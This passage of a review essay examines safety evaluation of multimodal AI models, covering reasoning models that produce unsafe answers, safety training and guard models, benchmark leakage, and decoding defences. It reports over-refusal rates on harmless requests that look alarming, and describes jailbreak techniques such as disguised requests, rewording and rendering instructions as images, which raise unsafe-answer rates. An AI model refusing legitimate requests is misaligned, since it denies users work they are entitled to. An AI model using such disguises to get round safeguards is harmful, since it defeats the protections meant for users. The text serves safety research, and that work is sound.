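| LLaVA-CoT | 77% | 90% |
| QVQ-Preview | 65% | 85% |
| Skywork-R1V | 80% | 91% |

Safe reasoning reduced the chance of an unsafe answer by 7 to 19 points, but most answers that followed it were still unsafe. Part of the reason is that the label "safe" covers both chains of thought that consider the danger and those that contain nothing harmful only because they never address the substance of the request. Lou and colleagues describe cases of the second kind, in which a model reasoned superficially and then gave the harmful content in its answer. In other cases, the model noticed the harmful intent but reclassified the request as educational or humorous, much like the overridden refusals in *HarmThoughts*.

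Reasoning models write more, so a judge who reads everything has more text in which to find something harmful. For R1-Onevision, 72.2% of the final answers were unsafe, and in another 14.2% of cases only the reasoning was unsafe, so a judge who counted both would report 86.4%. The main comparison with the base models uses the 72.2% figure, so the length of the chain of thought cannot account for the rise in unsafe answers on these requests, although longer final answers could.

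### Training models to reason about safety

Lou and colleagues also tried to repair two of the models. They took questions with pictures from existing safety datasets and had DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, write new reasoning from image descriptions and explicit safety guidelines. They then trained each model once on the reasoning and answers together and once on the answers alone.

| Model and test | Before | Reasoning and answers | Answers alone |
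|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision, unsafe answers on FigStep | 72.2% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| R1-Onevision, unsafe answers on MM-SafetyBench | 79.6% | 21.8% | 16.4% |
| R1-Onevision, safety score on SIUO | 17.3% | 71.3% | 63.5% |
| LLaVA-CoT, unsafe answers on FigStep | 84.8% | 12.2% | 28.6% |
| LLaVA-CoT, unsafe answers on MM-SafetyBench | 72.3% | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| LLaVA-CoT, safety score on SIUO | 27.0% | 74.9% | 67.7% |

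(FigStep and MM-SafetyBench are two of the three sets of disguised requests.)

Most of the improvement came from training on good answers alone. Adding reasoning helped further on FigStep and SIUO but made both models slightly worse on MM-SafetyBench, where deeper reasoning sometimes led them to classify a harmful input as neutral. Including reasoning may have practical advantages that these scores don't measure, because models trained on answers alone no longer produced a chain of thought and often gave only a brief stock refusal.

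*MSR-Align* (Xia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports even higher safety scores. Each of its training examples identifies what matters in the picture, cites a rule from a written safety policy and explains the decision. GPT-4o scored the examples, and only those with full marks entered the dataset. Three small multimodal models trained on it gave safe answers between 93% and 99% of the time on three benchmarks. The same models scored between 55% and 75% after training on either of two older datasets.

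This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the datasets also differ in their questions and in the quality of their answers. Xia and colleagues include no version of their dataset with the reasoning removed, though such a version did surprisingly well in the previous experiment. Some of their training questions come from the same source as one of the benchmarks, so the test partly uses material similar to the training data. The paper also gives two sizes for the dataset, 1,000 and 11,930 examples.

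They describe the models' general abilities as preserved or enhanced. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, all three lost between 0.4 and 2.5 points. These losses are small enough to accept if the safety gains are real, but MM-Vet does not measure over-refusal.

### Reasoning about intent without retraining

Retraining changes a model's parameters, so its effects are hard to separate from those of reasoning. *SIA* (Na, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem because it works entirely through prompts. A multimodal model describes the picture, infers what the user intends, and then answers using both the description and the inferred intent. Five worked examples show how to infer intent. In one, a question about which subject a teacher is teaching is a neutral request for information. In another, a question about what is written on some protesters' signs counts as a possible attempt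 to stir up criticism, which seems rather suspicious, since the user might simply want the signs read.

| Model | SIUO safety score, normal prompt | With a picture description | With the full method | Full method, no reasoning in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 19.3% | 36.5% | 51.5% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 31.1% | 41.1% | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 28.1% | 48.5% | 62.3% | 56.3% |

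Adding a written description of the picture gave between 41% and 60% of the full improvement, before the model had inferred anything about intent. Including reasoning in the worked examples raised LLaVA's and Gemma's scores but slightly lowered Mistral's. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/167, which suggests that SIUO has 167 items. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, the margin of error for a difference would then be about 10 points, so only LLaVA's gain from the reasoning is close to clear.

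The final prompt also tells the model to give a safe and responsible answer, and this instruction may account for some of the improvement. To measure its effect, Na and colleagues would need to add the same instruction to the normal prompt. The final prompt's effect on usefulness varied between models. LLaVA's effectiveness score fell from 92.2% to 77.8%, while Gemma's rose from 93.4% to 97.6%.

Guard models can also reason, and the question of recognition is simpler for them because they do not have to answer the user. In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained guards to write out their reasoning before labelling a prompt or an answer harmful or harmless. They used 123,000 training examples of text, images or both. The larger guard had an average F1 score of 78.3%, 19.3 points ahead of the nearest competitor. The F1 score balances how many harmful items a guard catches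 against how many of its warnings are correct.

That competitor, however, was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general-purpose model on which the researchers built their guard, without any guard training. The 19.3 points therefore reflect both the reasoning and the training on 123,000 labelled examples. The paper also tests a guard trained on the same data without the reasoning, which is a more useful comparison. That guard does worse, so the reasoning does seem to help here. Caution is still warranted because the test images come from the same collection as the training images, and because GPT-4o knew the correct label when it wrote the reasoning for each training example, so the guards learnt from justifications of known answers.

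More reasoning helped only slightly. A version of the larger guard that wrote 13.6% less text scored 77.2%, about a point lower.

### What the model reasons about

The experiments that leave a model's parameters unchanged provide the best evidence on reasoning itself. Shaikh and colleagues made text-davinci-003 much less safe by prompting it to think about the question, while Na and colleagues made three models safer by having them think about what the user wanted. Both methods produce additional reasoning, so its presence alone cannot explain the opposite results. The first prompt mostly led to reasoning about how to carry out the request, whereas the second led the models to consider first whether the request might be harmful. This difference in content is only a likely explanation, because the models, questions and instructions also differ.

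*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* proposes SafeThink, a method that steers a multimodal model towards safety during the early steps of its reasoning, without retraining the model or suppressing the rest of its reasoning. The paper reports substantial safety improvements with reasoning ability preserved. This suggests that the presence of reasoning is not the main danger, since redirecting the first few steps should not help so much if it were.

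A direct test would give one model the same harmful requests with each of two reasoning prompts of equal length. One prompt would ask the model to plan its answer, and the other would ask it to consider what the user might do with the answer. Both would set the same limit on the length of the final answer. The tester would also send harmless requests with both prompts, because a model told to look for bad intentions may wrongly find them in those requests.

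## How the image changes the effect of wording

If the typed words of a request already reveal the harm, a model can refuse without looking at the picture, so rewording the request mostly tests how the model handles text, even with a picture attached. Other requests use harmless words that become dangerous only together with the picture, and rewording them leaves the danger in place. In both cases, a tester who changes only the words can miss the risk that depends on the picture.

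### When the words give the harm away

Suppose a photograph shows a wet floor and the question is "Can I run on this wet floor?" Nobody needs the photograph to answer. For "Can I run here?", they do. Hu and colleagues built VLSBench because the typed questions in other multimodal safety benchmarks tended to be of the wet-floor kind, repeating whatever was risky in the picture. They call this visual leakage. If a judge $J$ labels a text $T$ and an image $I$ as safe or unsafe, an unsafe pair leaks when

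$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe}$$

To measure leakage, they had a version of Llama Guard that reads images judge each pair, and then the text alone.

| Benchmark | Harmful as a pair | Harmful as a pair and from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80% | 54.40% |
| JailbreakV | 65.36% | 65.00% |
| HarmBench, multimodal part | 30.91% | 30.00% |
| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% |

Nearly every pair that the judge considered harmful was also harmful without its picture. But the check gives no information about the pairs that the judge passed as safe, which were 69% of the HarmBench items. If the judge is bad at noticing harm that depends on a picture, the harmful pairs it missed would be in that group. Hu and colleagues also ran the check with GPT-4o, but any judge that relies mainly on text will tend to find leakage.

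They also trained models on safety examples, either with images or in text only. If a benchmark leaks, models trained only on the text examples should do well on it.

| Model and safety training | Safe answers, SafeBench | Safe answers, VLSBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, none | 50.6% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, text only | 96.4% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, with pictures | 99.2% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 87.2% | 13.8% |
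| Qwen2-VL-7B, text only | 98.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, with pictures | 100% | 78.4% |

On SafeBench, text-only training did almost as well as training with pictures, but it did worse on VLSBench, where GPT-4o had rewritten the questions to remove the harm from the text. Hu and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need training with pictures, which fits LLaVA's results better than Qwen's. Qwen improved 83% as much with text-only training as with pictures. Much of what it learnt from harmful text therefore carried over to dangers that only a picture reveals. Training with pictures also cut Qwen's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, from 53.8 to 30.3, while text-only training cut it to 46.5.

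In a rewording study, leakage means that a change in the unsafe-response rate may be unrelated to the picture. A model could refuse the original wording and comply with a misspelt version without using the picture either time.

### When each part is harmless alone

Several of the reasoning experiments used the SIUO benchmark from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025). It pairs pictures and texts that are each harmless alone but unsafe or inappropriate together. In one mild example, a user who has finished all their exams wants to sing a song to share the joy, and the picture shows a library.

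Such items are hard to produce. The researchers wrote 167 by hand and tried to generate more with GPT-4o, which produced 1,019 questions from a sample of 2,000 images. They also had it remove any text that repeated what was visible in the picture. An automatic safety check of the text alone left 964 questions, and people kept only 102.

Human evaluators rated the answers of 15 models, all now old, to the 167 handwritten items. GPT-4V did best, with 53.3% safe answers. The paper says 13 models scored below half, but its figures show 12, because GPT-4o (50.9%) and Gemini 1.5 (52.1%) also scored above half.

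The library request can be reworded as "I passed my exams and feel like singing" or "I wnat to sing a song". Both mean the same as the original and neither mentions the library, so a model that ignores the picture would encourage the singing every time. If testers report only how much the unsafe-response rate changes between wordings, this model will look perfectly stable even though it never recognised the problem. They need to report the rate itself as well as the change.

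A rewording can also leak information from the image into the text. Someone who can see the picture might naturally write "I want to sing in this library" as a paraphrase, which makes the problem much easier to notice. *SDEval* does something similar on purpose by putting a caption of the image before the question. For items like these, the tester has to check both that the new text preserves the intent and that it reveals no more of the picture than the old text did.

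### Putting the picture into words

A tester can replace a picture with a description in words and compare the answers to see whether a model handles a danger worse when part of it is in the picture. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 13 multimodal models. Each of its 1,087 safety items combines a picture and a question that carry little risk on their own. For the text-only control, Gemini merged the two into a single sentence with the same intent. One item, for example, might become "I've finished my exams and want to celebrate by singing in the library."

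Twelve of the 13 models gave fewer safe answers with the picture than with the sentence. The average difference was 6.8 percentage points. Ovis2.5-9B had the largest drop, from 50.0% to 36.2%, while Qwen3-VL-8B hardly changed (70.5% to 70.3%). MiniCPM-4.5 was the exception, and its rate of safe answers was 4.7 points higher with the picture. Even without pictures, no model gave safe answers much more than 70% of the time, so pictures cannot be the only cause of unsafe answers.

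For Qwen3-VL-8B, the picture raised the score by 26.4 points on requests for help with something harmful and by 16.6 points on items about private information. Its overall score was about the same with and without the picture, so the picture must have lowered its score considerably on the remaining items, where the question sounds harmless but the picture shows a hazard.

Liu and colleagues attribute the general loss to weak joint understanding of picture and text, but their comparison has two flaws. First, the control changes the wording as well as the form. When Gemini merges the picture and question, it also picks out the one detail in the picture that matters, which may be the hardest part of the task. Second, the selection of items favours the result. Of the items adapted from existing data sets, the researchers kept only those for which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had given an unsafe or doubtful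 answer with the picture. Selecting items that a model failed in one form tends to make the other form look safer, especially for that model.

The paper also compares text and picture versions of harmless requests that look alarming, which would show whether a model is merely cautious, but its tables give conflicting results. Qwen3-VL-8B answers 63.1% of the picture versions in one table and 84.1% in another. If the lower figure is right, the model with the best safety score also refused harmless requests most often.

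*CSR-Bench* provides better evidence that models rely too heavily on text, using harmless questions about pictures. It kept each picture and question the same and added a misleading passage. Across 16 models, average accuracy was 46.5% on the plain questions, 43.0% when a false description of the scene came first, and 31.4% when the question was followed by invented general knowledge, such as a claim that objects of different colours usually have different shapes. Because the picture stayed the same, the added text must have caused the 15-point drop. The models were mostly not misled by descriptions that plainly did not fit the picture, but they often accepted a plausible rule over what the picture showed.

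A second comparison of pictures with descriptions gives the opposite result on safety. In *MTMCS-Bench*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on conversations in which the user asks three questions about a picture. In the unsafe conversations, the harmful purpose either emerges gradually or is explicit from the start. GPT-5-mini rated how well each model noticed and responded to the danger on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 3.2 90B and Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher with the picture than with a text-only version of the conversation. The smaller LLaVA 1.6 7B scored slightly higher with the picture when the harm emerged gradually and lower when it was explicit. Claude Opus 4.5 was also less helpful with pictures in the harmless conversations that mirror the explicitly harmful ones, so general caution may explain part of its higher safety score.

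The two benchmarks could also disagree because they turn pictures into text differently, besides testing different models and scoring them differently. Gemini's merged sentences in *CSR-Bench* state the hazard. *MTMCS-Bench* instructed a model to replace details of the scene with general categories and to avoid openly harmful terms, which probably made the danger vaguer than in the picture. Whether the picture seems to help or hurt compared with a text-only control can therefore depend on how much the description reveals.

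### Putting the words into the picture

Converting text into an image of that text avoids this problem because the wording stays the same. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (September 2026), Lee, Yoon and Kim used this method on MM-SafetyBench. They compared typed instructions with images of the same instructions on three open multimodal models with 32 to 38 billion parameters.

The comparison was repeated for each of the benchmark's 13 scenarios in four formats: text only, with a generated picture, with a key phrase as an image, and with both. That makes 156 comparisons across the three models. The image of the instruction drew more unsafe answers in 126 of them. The average rise was 6.99 percentage points, with 3.7 for Qwen2.5-VL, 7.9 for InternVL3 and 9.3 for LLaVA-v1.6. In *SDEval*, too, showing the request as a picture of text reduced safety more than any other change.

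In the text-only format, the average rise was 11.6 points, but it was over 20 points for legal opinions, health consultations and government decisions, and only about 2 points for illegal activity. Without the first three subjects, the average would be 7.9 points. Answering a legal or medical question is less clearly harmful than helping with a crime, so the overall average overstates the effect on the most serious requests.

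Misreading the text in the images is an unlikely explanation, because smaller versions of the same models copied harmless passages from images almost perfectly, and misreading would more likely make a model look safer, as it did for PALO in the multilingual tests. Lee and colleagues did not test different wordings, so their result does not show whether a misspelling or paraphrase has more effect in an image than in typed text.

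Typed and pictured text also have different effects in harmless question answering, the main subject of their study. They gave 13 models a passage, either typed or as an image, that contradicted the answer the model would otherwise give. On one of their two data sets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image 32 points more often than the typed passage, while the smaller LLaVA model followed it 15.5 points less often. Models therefore don't consistently follow one format more than the other.

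Some of this variation comes from how images are processed before they reach the language model. On a scale from −100 for following only typed text to 100 for following only images, a Qwen2.5-VL model scored 9.7. When the researchers cut its images into pieces the way LLaVA does, without changing the model, its score fell to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. The reverse change barely affected LLaVA's score, so image processing can't be the only cause.

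### Changing the picture and keeping the words

*MTMCS-Bench* also includes material for the reverse test, in which the image changes and the text stays the same. For each of 752 photographs, an image-editing model made three variants that keep the main objects, layout and safety-relevant details but slightly change the viewpoint and appearance. The benchmark reuses each photograph's conversations with its variants. In the library example, the variants might show the same reading room from another angle or in evening light, and the right answer about singing would not change.

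This could detect a weakness that rewording misses. A model might recognise danger only in pictures that look a certain way, just as the imaginary keyword matcher recognises it only in certain words. The paper's main results do not separate the original photographs from their variants, so they do not show how stable the models are when a picture's appearance changes.

Image edits need the same kind of check as paraphrases. An edit that blurs the bookshelves could make the library look like an ordinary room, where singing would be fine.

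The benchmark also varies the user's purpose while keeping the picture. Each unsafe conversation has a harmless partner that shares two of its three questions, and models had to pick the user's intent from four descriptions. When the harm emerged gradually, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly for 93.4% of the harmless conversations but only 49.0% of the unsafe ones. GPT 5.2 chose correctly for 92.5% and 74.8%, respectively. These figures combine the versions with and without pictures. Qwen's high score on harmless conversations is therefore partly due to a tendency to assume that the user's intent is harmless. A model that assumes this regardless of the wording or picture will give consistent answers but often misjudge unsafe conversations.

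### Isolating what the picture adds

None of these comparisons shows whether a picture makes rewording more or less effective. For that, a tester needs the original and the reworded request, each with and without the picture. With $U$ for the unsafe-response rate, the quantity of interest is

$$D = \left(U^{\text{image}}_{\text{reworded}} - U^{\text{image}}_{\text{original}}\right) - \left(U^{\text{no image}}_{\text{reworded}} - U^{\text{no image}}_{\text{original}}\right)$$

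Statisticians call $D$ the interaction. These figures are invented:

| | Original wording | Reworded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the image | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
| Without the image | 8% | 14% | +6 points |
| Difference | +4 points | +6 points | **2 points** |

Rewording the prompt raises the unsafe-response rate by 8 points with the picture and by 6 points without it. Those 6 points reflect how the model handles text, and only the other 2 depend on the picture. A tester who ran only the top row would see the 8-point rise but couldn't separate these two parts. The picture also has a separate effect, raising the unsafe-response rate by 4 points even with the original wording.

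Small interactions are hard to measure because $D$ combines the random errors of four rates. If the four sets of answers were unrelated, the 95% margin of error in this example would be about 6.6 points with 400 requests. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 4,400 requests. The real margin is usually narrower because each request appears in all four versions.

Whether the image strengthens or weakens the effect of rewording can depend on the scale used. Rewording raised the unsafe-response rate from 12% to 20% with the image and from 8% to 14% without it. The increase with the image was larger in percentage points (8 versus 6) but smaller in relative terms (67% versus 75%). Publishing all four rates lets readers make either comparison.

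"Without the image" can also mean several things. Removing the picture may leave a question about something that isn't there. When Hu and colleagues removed the images from 200 VLSBench items, Qwen2-VL-7B's refusal rate rose from 1.0% to 19.5%. Some of those refusals may only have pointed out that the picture was missing, but the totals don't separate these from other refusals. Replacing the picture with a plain black image, as in the multilingual experiment with PALO, preserves the format of the prompt but not the sense of the question.

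Items like the library request are harmless without the picture. Encouraging the singing is then a good answer, so the unsafe-response rate should be close to zero in every wording, and $D$ reduces to the change in that rate with the picture. A written description of the picture is a better control for these items. The merged sentences in *CSR-Bench* alter the request, but the tester can avoid this by writing one description per picture and putting it before both the original and the reworded request.

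Hu and colleagues used captions in roughly this way, but with only one wording. Replacing the picture with a caption raised Qwen2-VL-7B's share of safe answers from 16.0% to 22.5% and lowered InternVL2.5-8B's from 17.0% to 11.5%. With 200 items, neither change is clearly larger than chance could produce, so their conclusion that captions make multimodal models safer needs more support.

None of the studies discussed here fills all four cells:

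| Study | Image, original wording | Image, reworded | No image, original wording | No image, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SDEval* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *CSR-Bench* | Yes | No | No | Yes, as a merged sentence |
| *MTMCS-Bench* | Yes | No | No | Yes, as a rewritten conversation |

Across the last two studies, the wording and the picture change together, so their effects cannot be separated. Combining *SDEval* with the August 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues would not help either, because the two studies used different requests, models and scores.

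Lee and colleagues come closest in structure, although they changed the instruction's form, not its wording. Turning the instruction into an image raised unsafe answers by 11.6 points with no other picture and by 5.0 points with a generated picture, which would be an interaction of −6.6 points. But the formats differ in more than the generated picture, because some also move a key phrase out of the text. Unsafe answers also had less room to rise when a generated picture was included, since LLaVA-v1.6-34B already gave them to at least 78% of typed requests with such a picture in every scenario.

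*SDEval* lacks only the bottom row of the design, the tests without images. Its researchers could add these by sending the same original and reworded MLLMGuard questions without their pictures, provided that the questions still make sense on their own.

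## Why rewording changes the answer, and whether newer models are steadier

A model may refuse a request in one wording and help in another because its safety training covered fewer forms of language than its general training. Or it may have memorised the original test item, or the new wording may distract it or be hard for it to understand. The request may also lie so close to the boundary between answering and refusing that almost any edit can change the decision. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

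| Explanation | Rewording harmful requests written after the model's training | Rewording harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow safety training | Weakens refusals as much as on older requests | The model still answers well |
| Memorised test items | Has little effect | The model still answers well |
| Distraction or poor understanding | Changes answers as much as on older requests | Answers get worse |
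| Unstable boundary | Changes decisions in both directions | The model refuses some borderline requests in one wording only |

*Jailbroken* (2023), a text-only study, uses the term "mismatched generalisation" for the gap between general training and safety training. If this gap is the cause, the most dangerous wordings are those that the model interprets well but that were rare in its safety training. A wording it can barely interpret should mostly produce nonsense. The Bengali results fit this pattern, because Qwen3-VL interprets Bengali better than PALO does and gave more unsafe answers in it.

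As a simple picture of an unstable boundary, suppose a model scores every request and refuses those above zero. If rewording moves scores by at most 1, the model will refuse a request that scores 5 in every wording, but its answer to one that scores 0.5 will depend on the wording. The false refusals that rewording caused in text-only tests fit this account. Multimodal models show something similar. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested a defence that paraphrases each prompt before the model answers and filters out improbable text. On harmless requests that look alarming, the defence cut Qwen3-VL-32B's refusals from 23.7% to 7.7% but raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's from 7.3% to 14.3%. Paraphrasing may have removed alarming words that triggered Qwen's refusals, so keyword matching could explain part of the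 drop.

Models seem to differ in more than where they draw this boundary. If that were the only difference, models that refuse more harmless requests should help with fewer harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between the two rates across 21 language models (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. With only 21 models, however, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41.

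### Do SDEval's falling scores show memorisation?

Wang and colleagues infer from the falling scores in SDEval that models may simply have memorised which answers are safe, and that benchmark data has leaked into their training. But they also write that their changes make the questions harder and distract the models. If so, scores would fall even for a model that had never seen the benchmark. They take the fall as evidence that rewording has reduced the leakage problem, which assumes that leakage had inflated the original scores. The smaller losses on capability benchmarks do not show whether leakage caused the fall, because those benchmarks are public too.

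*MMBench-Live* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which leaked test data inflated the scores of larger models more. If models do worse after rewording because they memorised the test, larger models should therefore lose more. In SDEval's results, however, the larger model lost slightly fewer perfect answers than the smaller one in the LLaVA, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Yi families. Only InternVL-3 partly fits the prediction. Its 78-billion-parameter version lost 17.6 points, compared with 8.6 for the 9-billion version, but the 14-billion version lost only 5.7.

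The age of the models offers a better test. MLLMGuard, the benchmark behind these scores, appeared in June 2024. Six of the 17 models came out earlier (the two LLaVA models, the two Yi-VL models, DeepSeek-VL and InternVL-Chat-V1.5), so they cannot have trained on the published benchmark. These averages come from the paper's figures:

| Models | Perfect answers, original | Loss in points | Share of perfect answers lost |
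|---|---|---|---|
| Six released before MLLMGuard | 23.9% | 5.9 | 25% |
| The other eleven | 41.7% | 9.1 | 22% |

(GPT-4o first appeared in May 2024, but OpenAI has updated it since and the paper does not name a version, so it counts among the eleven.)

The newer models lost more points, as we would expect if they had memorised the benchmark, but they also started with higher scores. As a share of their original scores, the older models lost at least as much. SDEval's separate results for each text change also come from InternVL-Chat-V1.5, so memorising the published benchmark cannot explain that model's 13-point loss from word replacement. The model could still have seen older material that went into MLLMGuard, since Wang and colleagues report that most safety benchmarks, including MLLMGuard, draw on existing open datasets. A change of scorer could also explain part of the loss.

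### The control that would decide it

To test for memorisation directly, a tester would apply the same changes to two sets of harmful requests, one from the benchmark and one written after the model's training data was collected. Suppose rewording raises the unsafe-response rate from 10% to 18% on the old set and from 14% to 19% on the new one. The 5-point rise on the new set cannot come from memorising those items. The old set rises by 8 points, so if the two sets are otherwise alike, memorisation could account for only the extra 3.

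The sets have to match in subject, difficulty and how openly they state the harm. In a multimodal test, the harm must also depend on the picture to the same degree in each set. A new item can repeat an old one, so a recent date is not enough. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) makes this point about language-model benchmarks in general. The sets also have to be large, because this comparison combines four rates, as the earlier comparison with and without pictures did.

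No study discussed here has run this control on reworded harmful requests with pictures. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, came close to its logic with harmless questions. They deliberately trained two multimodal models on test questions and their answers. They then edited each picture so that a different answer became correct, for example by changing the number on a speed-limit sign. These are results on the benchmark MMStar:

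| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Accuracy, changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, trained on the test three times | 54.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, trained on the test three times | 96.0% | 63.6% |

The clean models did better on the changed questions, so the changes made the questions easier. Greater difficulty therefore cannot explain why the contaminated models did worse. SDEval does not check that its reworded questions are no harder for a model that has not seen the originals.

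Another of their experiments shows that a falling score can be misleading. They rotated the order of the multiple-choice options and counted a question as correct only if the model got every version right. Among the models that had not trained on the test, LLaVA lost 11.7 points and Qwen lost 6.1. The LLaVA model that had trained on it three times gained 1.2 points.

Memorisation can also survive rewording, so a stable score does not prove that a model never saw the benchmark. When Park and colleagues trained LLaVA three times on paraphrases that shared few phrases with the original questions, it scored 62.2% on the original wording, against 37.8% for the clean model. The pictures stayed the same, so the model may have learnt to link each picture with an answer. For this reason, Park and colleagues warn that changing only the text may fail to expose contamination in a multimodal model. *Silicon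 Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies of test questions from training data does not end contamination, because related material can still lead a model to the answer.

To test whether a model has memorised its refusals, a tester would have to make a harmful request harmless with a small change and see whether the model still refuses. The change has to make the memorised answer wrong, as editing the speed-limit sign does in the picture-editing method, and refusing stays right if the request is reworded but still harmful. An overcautious model would also refuse the harmless version, so the tester would need to make the same changes to new requests for comparison.

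### Safety tests that come close

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares a 2024 collection of harmful text prompts with modernised ones, using the same judge for both. In English, two models had perfect scores on both sets, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly on the new prompts, and the others did worse. The models that did worse may have memorised the old prompts, or the new prompts may be harder. Applying the same rewordings to both collections would help to separate these explanations, but the benchmark does not do this.

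Guard models also do worse on new requests, but much of that gap can come from the mix of prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that the text-only guard LlamaGuard-3-8B scored 51.1% on public prompts and 24.8% on new ones. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. Because this guard lets most prompts through, catching only 21.8% of the harmful ones in the whole collection, it scores lower on a set with fewer harmless prompts. Its poor score on the new prompts is therefore not evidence that it memorised the public ones.

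Qwen3Guard-8B's 57-point gap is harder to dismiss, because the model did well on both harmful and harmless prompts overall. Yet its accuracy varied by only one point when the researcher changed the instructions around the prompts in seven ways. A guard model can evidently handle format changes consistently and still miss harm in a new context. The researcher acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination.

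Zhu and colleagues replaced the worst 20% or 50% of items in existing multimodal safety benchmarks with new ones. They selected items for quality, so any change in scores could come from the items being better as well as from their being new.

*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, is better suited. Its first version has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 confidential official prompts, all in English and similar in design. A tenth of the practice set is public, and MLCommons keeps further prompts in reserve to check for overfitting. A tester with access to the confidential prompts could reword them and the public ones in the same ways, then compare how far scores fall on each set. A multimodal version would also need confidential pictures.

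Even a clear difference would not prove that a model had memorised particular items. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that developers tend to keep the methods that do well on a popular benchmark, and can overfit to it in good faith. Test items that developers never see prevent both memorisation and this kind of overfitting.

### Making the model weigh the picture

Changing how a model generates answers can give further evidence about why it fails. Liu and colleagues propose SafeCoDe, a method that gives the picture more weight when the model chooses its words, without changing the model's parameters.

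The first test was whether a model used the picture at all. MSSBench, the main benchmark, pairs the same innocent question with a safe and an unsafe scene, such as practising a golf swing outdoors or in a cramped office. In ordinary conversation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B helped almost regardless of the scene. It responded correctly to 7.33% of the unsafe scenes, and to exactly the same share when a blank image replaced each picture.

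SafeCoDe runs the model on the real picture and on a copy blurred by random noise. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score $z$, and the method calculates

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{real picture}} - \alpha \, z_{\text{noisy picture}}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how much of the noisy picture's score it subtracts. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the word "Sure" scores 4 with either picture, while "Careful" scores 3.5 with the real picture and 1 with the noisy one. The new scores are 2 for "Sure" and 3 for "Careful", so the word that depends on the picture wins.

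A second multimodal model, the judge, then classifies the situation as safe or unsafe based on the question, the picture and a caption. For roughly the first five tokens of the answer, SafeCoDe raises the scores of words that begin refusals if the verdict is unsafe and lowers them if safe. The table shows results with GPT-4o as the judge. The last column comes from MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that look alarming.

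| Model | Unsafe scenes handled correctly | Safe scenes handled correctly | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2.5% | 99.5% | 7.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B with SafeCoDe | 30.1% | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 12.8% | 95.3% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with SafeCoDe | 37.0% | 94.0% | 6.3% |

Both models became much safer and did only slightly worse on the safe scenes, though they still mishandled more than 60% of the unsafe ones. With a defensive text added to the prompt, Qwen3-VL caught more of the unsafe scenes (55.4%) but refused 37.3% of the harmless requests.

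Comparing pictures without the outside judge still raised Qwen3-VL's score on unsafe scenes to 37.3%, so the model must already have been extracting useful information from the picture without acting on it. This supports distraction or poor use of the input over memorisation as the explanation. But the comparison alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score only from 7.3% to 9.5%, and Qwen3-VL needed the judge for most of its improvement on questions about what a household robot or similar assistant should do.

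These gains are for danger shown in the picture. Liu and colleagues also report low rates of harmful answers on several sets of disguised requests, but their "TYPO" condition changes the images, not the spelling of the question. It is therefore unclear whether SafeCoDe helps with misspelt or mixed-language questions, and it might not if the judge also misinterprets them. SafeCoDe also increases running time by 15% to 24%, and it needs the token scores, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models.

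### Does safety training carry over?

If narrow safety training is the problem, one remedy is to train on requests in many wordings. To test whether the gain extends to kinds of rewording absent from the training, a developer could train one copy of a model on paraphrases and translations and another on the same requests in their original wording, then test both on misspelled requests. Testing both on harmless requests with the same misspellings would show whether the varied training also makes the model refuse harmless requests more often, as happened with the version of Zephyr 7B trained to resist nonsense strings.

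Evidence from a different kind of test suggests that safety training can transfer poorly. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) contains 195 conversations about everyday tasks, most with several pictures. The user always has a harmless aim, but something earlier in the conversation makes a later request dangerous. In one, the user cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to slice tomatoes on the same unwashed board. A model passes if it deals with the danger once there is enough evidence of it and gives no unsafe advice at any point.

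They applied five existing safety methods to two small models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and its reasoning version, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. These are the results for three of the methods:

| Method | Instruct, safe | Instruct, helpful | Thinking, safe | Thinking, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
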